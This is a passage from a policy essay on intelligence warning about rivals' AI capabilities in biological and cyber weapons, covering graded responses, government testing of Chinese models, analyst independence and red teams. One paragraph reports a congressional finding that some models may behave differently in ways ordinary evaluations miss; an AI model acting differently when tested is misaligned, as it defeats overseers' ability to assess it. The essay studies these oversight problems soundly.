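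| Strong, independent evidence of a weapon and of a decision to use it | Considers force among other options | Doubt about either the weapon or the decision |

At the first level, the purpose of a warning is readiness. Davis describes a test that a working group on intelligence reform proposed in 1996. Under this test, a warning succeeds if the country was at an appropriate level of readiness when it was attacked, even if the attack surprised it. A capability-based warning can pass this test even if the feared weapon never appears. The cost-loss rule also supports minor precautions when the risk is low.

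The best precedent for the second level is India in 1995, when an American protest may have stopped a nuclear test, but India may also have learned from it how to hide the next one. A government that confronts a rival with evidence should therefore expect to see less of what that rival is doing afterward.

The third level resembles President Bush's refusal to bomb Syria's reactor without firm intelligence of a weapons program, but it also requires evidence of a decision to use the weapon. The Al-Shifa strike shows the risk of acting on a single soil sample. Mazarr doubts that intelligence on a rival's AI would often be good enough to justify a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets a much lower bar, since its MAIM proposal would threaten sabotage before any new weapon exists.

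### The opening case again

The minister in the opening case has accurate reports that the rival could develop a weapon faster than before and that nobody has found evidence of a decision to build one. This puts the rival at the first level. The minister orders tests of the rival's model, pays for wastewater monitoring and spare vaccine production capacity, and tells collectors to look for the items on the intent-based analyst's list. The minister can do all this without deciding which analyst is right, and the health service could use most of it in an ordinary epidemic.

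How closely a government should watch depends on the capability. It should watch a model that crosses a threshold in biology more closely than one that speeds up all of science, and a narrow tool for modifying pathogens most closely of all.

Eight months later, a source reports that army officers have taken over a pathogen laboratory. In the weapons example, such a report raised the chance of a program to about 33%, so an innocent explanation is still more likely. The government asks the rival about the laboratory, proposes a visit and looks for a second source. If the rival produces records of a vaccine trial that outside scientists can check, the minister can return to the first level. If the rival refuses, and a second source describes tests of a spraying device on a military range, the government shares the evidence with its allies and stops selling equipment to that institute, but continues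 selling to the rival's hospitals.

Force would become an option only if the government had evidence of a planned attack, such as orders brought by a defector and confirmed by other sources. Even then, it might not know where the weapon was, and a nuclear-armed rival could retaliate.

American limits on chip sales to China do not fit this scheme well, because the United States imposed them without waiting for program indicators. The limits may still be prudent, but China sees them as pressure, so a government should not count them as non-threatening precautions.

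### Testing the rival's models

*Red Lines*, which Daniel Remler wrote for CNAS, makes the most detailed proposals for watching Chinese AI. He wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, and to give officials any classified findings within 96 hours. Congress would provide $10–20 million a year for the work. Energy Department laboratories would test Chinese models in secret on military planning, autonomous cyber attacks and biological weapons design. American diplomats would meet nine close partners every month to share findings and agree on common tests, and would disband the group if it achieved nothing measurable in its first year.

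When Remler made these proposals in June 2026, the department had published only three assessments, all late. By August it had published five, according to his follow-up article in Just Security, *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026). Assessments were also coming out faster. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared 22 days after the model's release. The British and American testing institutes took seven days to publish a joint preliminary assessment of the cyber abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They finished before Moonshot was due to release the weights, so defenders had a few days' notice before anyone could download the model.

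Seventy-two hours is probably enough to find obvious weaknesses, but a low score after so little testing could give false reassurance. The minimum tests Remler lists for the public assessments also have little to do with weapons. They check whether outsiders can hijack the model, whether users can get around its safeguards with prompts, and whether it repeats Communist Party positions. The secret tests matter much more for warning. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) said in November that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

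Sharing test results with allies would let several governments check each other's work, but it can also spread a mistake. German intelligence controlled access to the Iraqi informant known as Curveball, and American agencies believed his claims about Iraq's biological weapons without being able to question him properly. Allies would do better to test the same model separately before comparing results.

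Analysts can also watch more than models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor a rival's computing power without its cooperation. That would help them estimate the rival's general AI capability, though they would learn little about what the capability is for.

### Preparing without racing

Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy is meant to help the United States avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, and keep its long-term options open. They don't present it as a way to win the race to AGI or to slow it down. They model it on the developments that made the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War more stable.

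Making hospitals, power grids and data centers harder to disable fits the first level well because it is useful whether the rival turns out to be hostile or harmless. The other half of the strategy, new capabilities to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, fits less well because a rival might find them hard to distinguish from preparations for an attack.

Participants in a RAND exercise about a "robot insurgency" reached similar priorities. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Gregory Smith, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that they wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan, all in place before a crisis. This is evidence of what experienced people would want, but not that these measures would work. The spending could still be useful if no attack comes. RAND researcher Brian Jackson argues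 that resilience could give a company or country an advantage if damaging AI accidents become more common.

### Who should judge the rival's progress?

People who build AI gain money and freedom when their government believes a rival is close behind. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considered what would happen if the American government took over AGI development. She recommended that a separate body track rivals' progress, so that the builders could not exaggerate it to justify going faster. That body would also prepare detailed plans for crises such as the theft of a model or a threat of war.

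Her precedent is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Several of its scientists later thought that false beliefs about German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious. Better intelligence might not have made it more cautious, though. By late 1944 an American mission in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project continued at full speed.

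The missile gap is a rough test of whether separating analysts from weapons buyers improves forecasts. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, made the highest forecast in 1960. The CIA had no missiles to buy, but its forecast was still far too high. The Army and Navy came closest, but they were competing with the Air Force for money, which gave them a reason to doubt its figures. Independence probably helps, but independent analysts can share the same wrong assumption.

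Separation also has a drawback. In a 1983 study of how American agencies judged hazards such as toxic chemicals, which Hastings-Woodhouse discusses, the National Research Council called for a clear distinction between assessing a risk and managing it. It did not recommend separate staffs, because they might not talk to each other enough. The problem could be worse in AI, since many of the best experts work for the companies whose influence the government is trying to limit.

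Analysts need protection from politicians as well. In August 2026 Khanna (2026), a senior House Democrat, complained to the commerce secretary that CAISI had lost two leaders since April, one of them after four days. He also asked about press reports that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing assessments. He opposes the administration and was relying on those reports, but the risk of political interference is real. The Commerce Department assesses Chinese AI, restricts chip exports and promotes American AI abroad, so an inconvenient finding could embarrass it in several ways.

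### Guarding against both errors

Analysts can reduce the danger of a miss by stating what a rival could do, and the danger of a false alarm by stating separately what it is likely to do. The capability-based analyst might write that the rival could produce a new agent within 18 months of a decision, and that there is about a 2% chance that it already has a program. The minister is then less likely to mistake the first statement for the second. Analysts can estimate probabilities well. In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them accurate and, if anything, too cautious, although forecasts about secret weapons programs are much harder to score.

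An estimate of net capability shows the minister which defenses to improve. Suppose AI lets the rival design a new agent in two months instead of twelve, while the neighbor needs ten months to make a vaccine. If the neighbor cuts that to three months, the rival can do less harm even though its laboratories are as good as before. Intelligence analysts can't make this estimate alone, because the health ministry has the figures on vaccine development.

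Analysts can avoid settling on one explanation too early by using analysis of competing hypotheses, in which they list every plausible explanation and look for evidence against each one. In the opening case, the model might belong to a drug industry, a defensive program, a hedging government or a weapons program. A powerful model is consistent with all four, so its power alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

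The method helps expose weak evidence, but it may not make judgments more accurate. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami found that analysts who had just learned the method did slightly worse on a probability problem than colleagues who used no particular method. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up properly and then combined several analysts' answers, the average error fell by 61%. A minister could get some of this benefit by asking several analysts for separate estimates and averaging them.

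Red teams, which argue from the enemy's point of view or challenge the accepted view, have a mixed record. In 1976 the CIA let outside critics known as Team B write a competing estimate of Soviet forces. Officials had picked members who already thought the CIA was too complacent. The team predicted that the Soviets would have about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, roughly twice the actual number. It also treated a lack of evidence for a new submarine detection system as a possible sign that the Soviets had secretly deployed one. Israel created a devil's advocate unit in military intelligence after the surprise attack of 1973, but Hamas still surprised the country in October 2023. Asking one team to argue that a rival's program is harmless and another to argue that it is dangerous might at least avoid Team B's bias.

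In September 2002 Davis wrote that CIA analysts had substantially increased their use of red teams, devil's advocates and competing assessments. A month later the American intelligence agencies completed their mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. Training people in these techniques is evidently not enough, though the techniques may still be useful, since analysts may not have applied them properly to Iraq.

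Officials have to reconsider a standing warning if it has an expiry date, but renewal can become a habit. In December 2015 the Department of Homeland Security added general bulletins to its terrorism alerts. Each had an end date, and for several years officials usually replaced an expiring bulletin with another. There seems to be no good test of whether expiry dates improve warnings. The dates would probably work better if someone other than the original author had to approve each renewal and name the new evidence for it.

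### If the rival hides its program

The Soviet Union hid most of its biological weapons program for years, and a government that waited for clear indicators would have waited too long. The graded system addresses part of this objection because it requires indicators only for pressure and force, so a government can build defenses without them. Disease monitoring and spare vaccine capacity would have been worth having in 1975 whether or not anyone understood what Biopreparat was doing.

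Dropping that requirement would also do a lot of harm. In the weapons example, about 98% of the rivals that crossed the threshold had no program. A government that pressured all of them would give many innocent rivals new reasons to distrust it.

The objection is much harder to answer for cyber weapons, which need no factory or test range. The second level might never occur, so the defender would have to depend almost entirely on repairing its own systems in advance. A small stock of a highly infectious agent raises a similar problem if no vaccine exists and making one takes years. Insiders revealed much of the Soviet program, so a government can spend more on recruiting them in these cases, but it can't count on finding one in time.

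### If the precautions alarm the rival

Even a proposal to test models can look hostile to the other side. In September 2026 the Chinese website Huxiu published a translation of *Red Lines*, with an introduction that described the paper's security threats as material for lobbying the American government to suppress China. The introduction is one website's commentary and not evidence of what Chinese leaders think, but its suspicion has a basis. Remler wants assessments partly to guide tighter restrictions, and he argues that the most effective policies would "degrade China's overall capacity to develop and use AI". A government that wants its tests to count as a precaution would have to separate them from that goal, for instance by testing American and European models the same way and publishing the results together.

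Precautions also differ in how useful they would be to an attacker. Repairing hospital software would barely help one. Vaccinating soldiers against one rare agent is more ambiguous, because a country planning to use that agent would do the same. The American projects revealed in 2001 showed that secret research on new pathogens is worse still. A government can reduce suspicion by choosing measures that also work against natural outbreaks and ordinary criminals, announcing them early, and sharing disease data with the rival.

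A government can't completely remove the suspicion that it is preparing for war. The KGB once treated blood drives as a possible sign of nuclear war, so a frightened government may see a threat in almost anything. Timing may help, because a vaccine reserve built over five quiet years should look less like preparation for war than one assembled in a week during a crisis.
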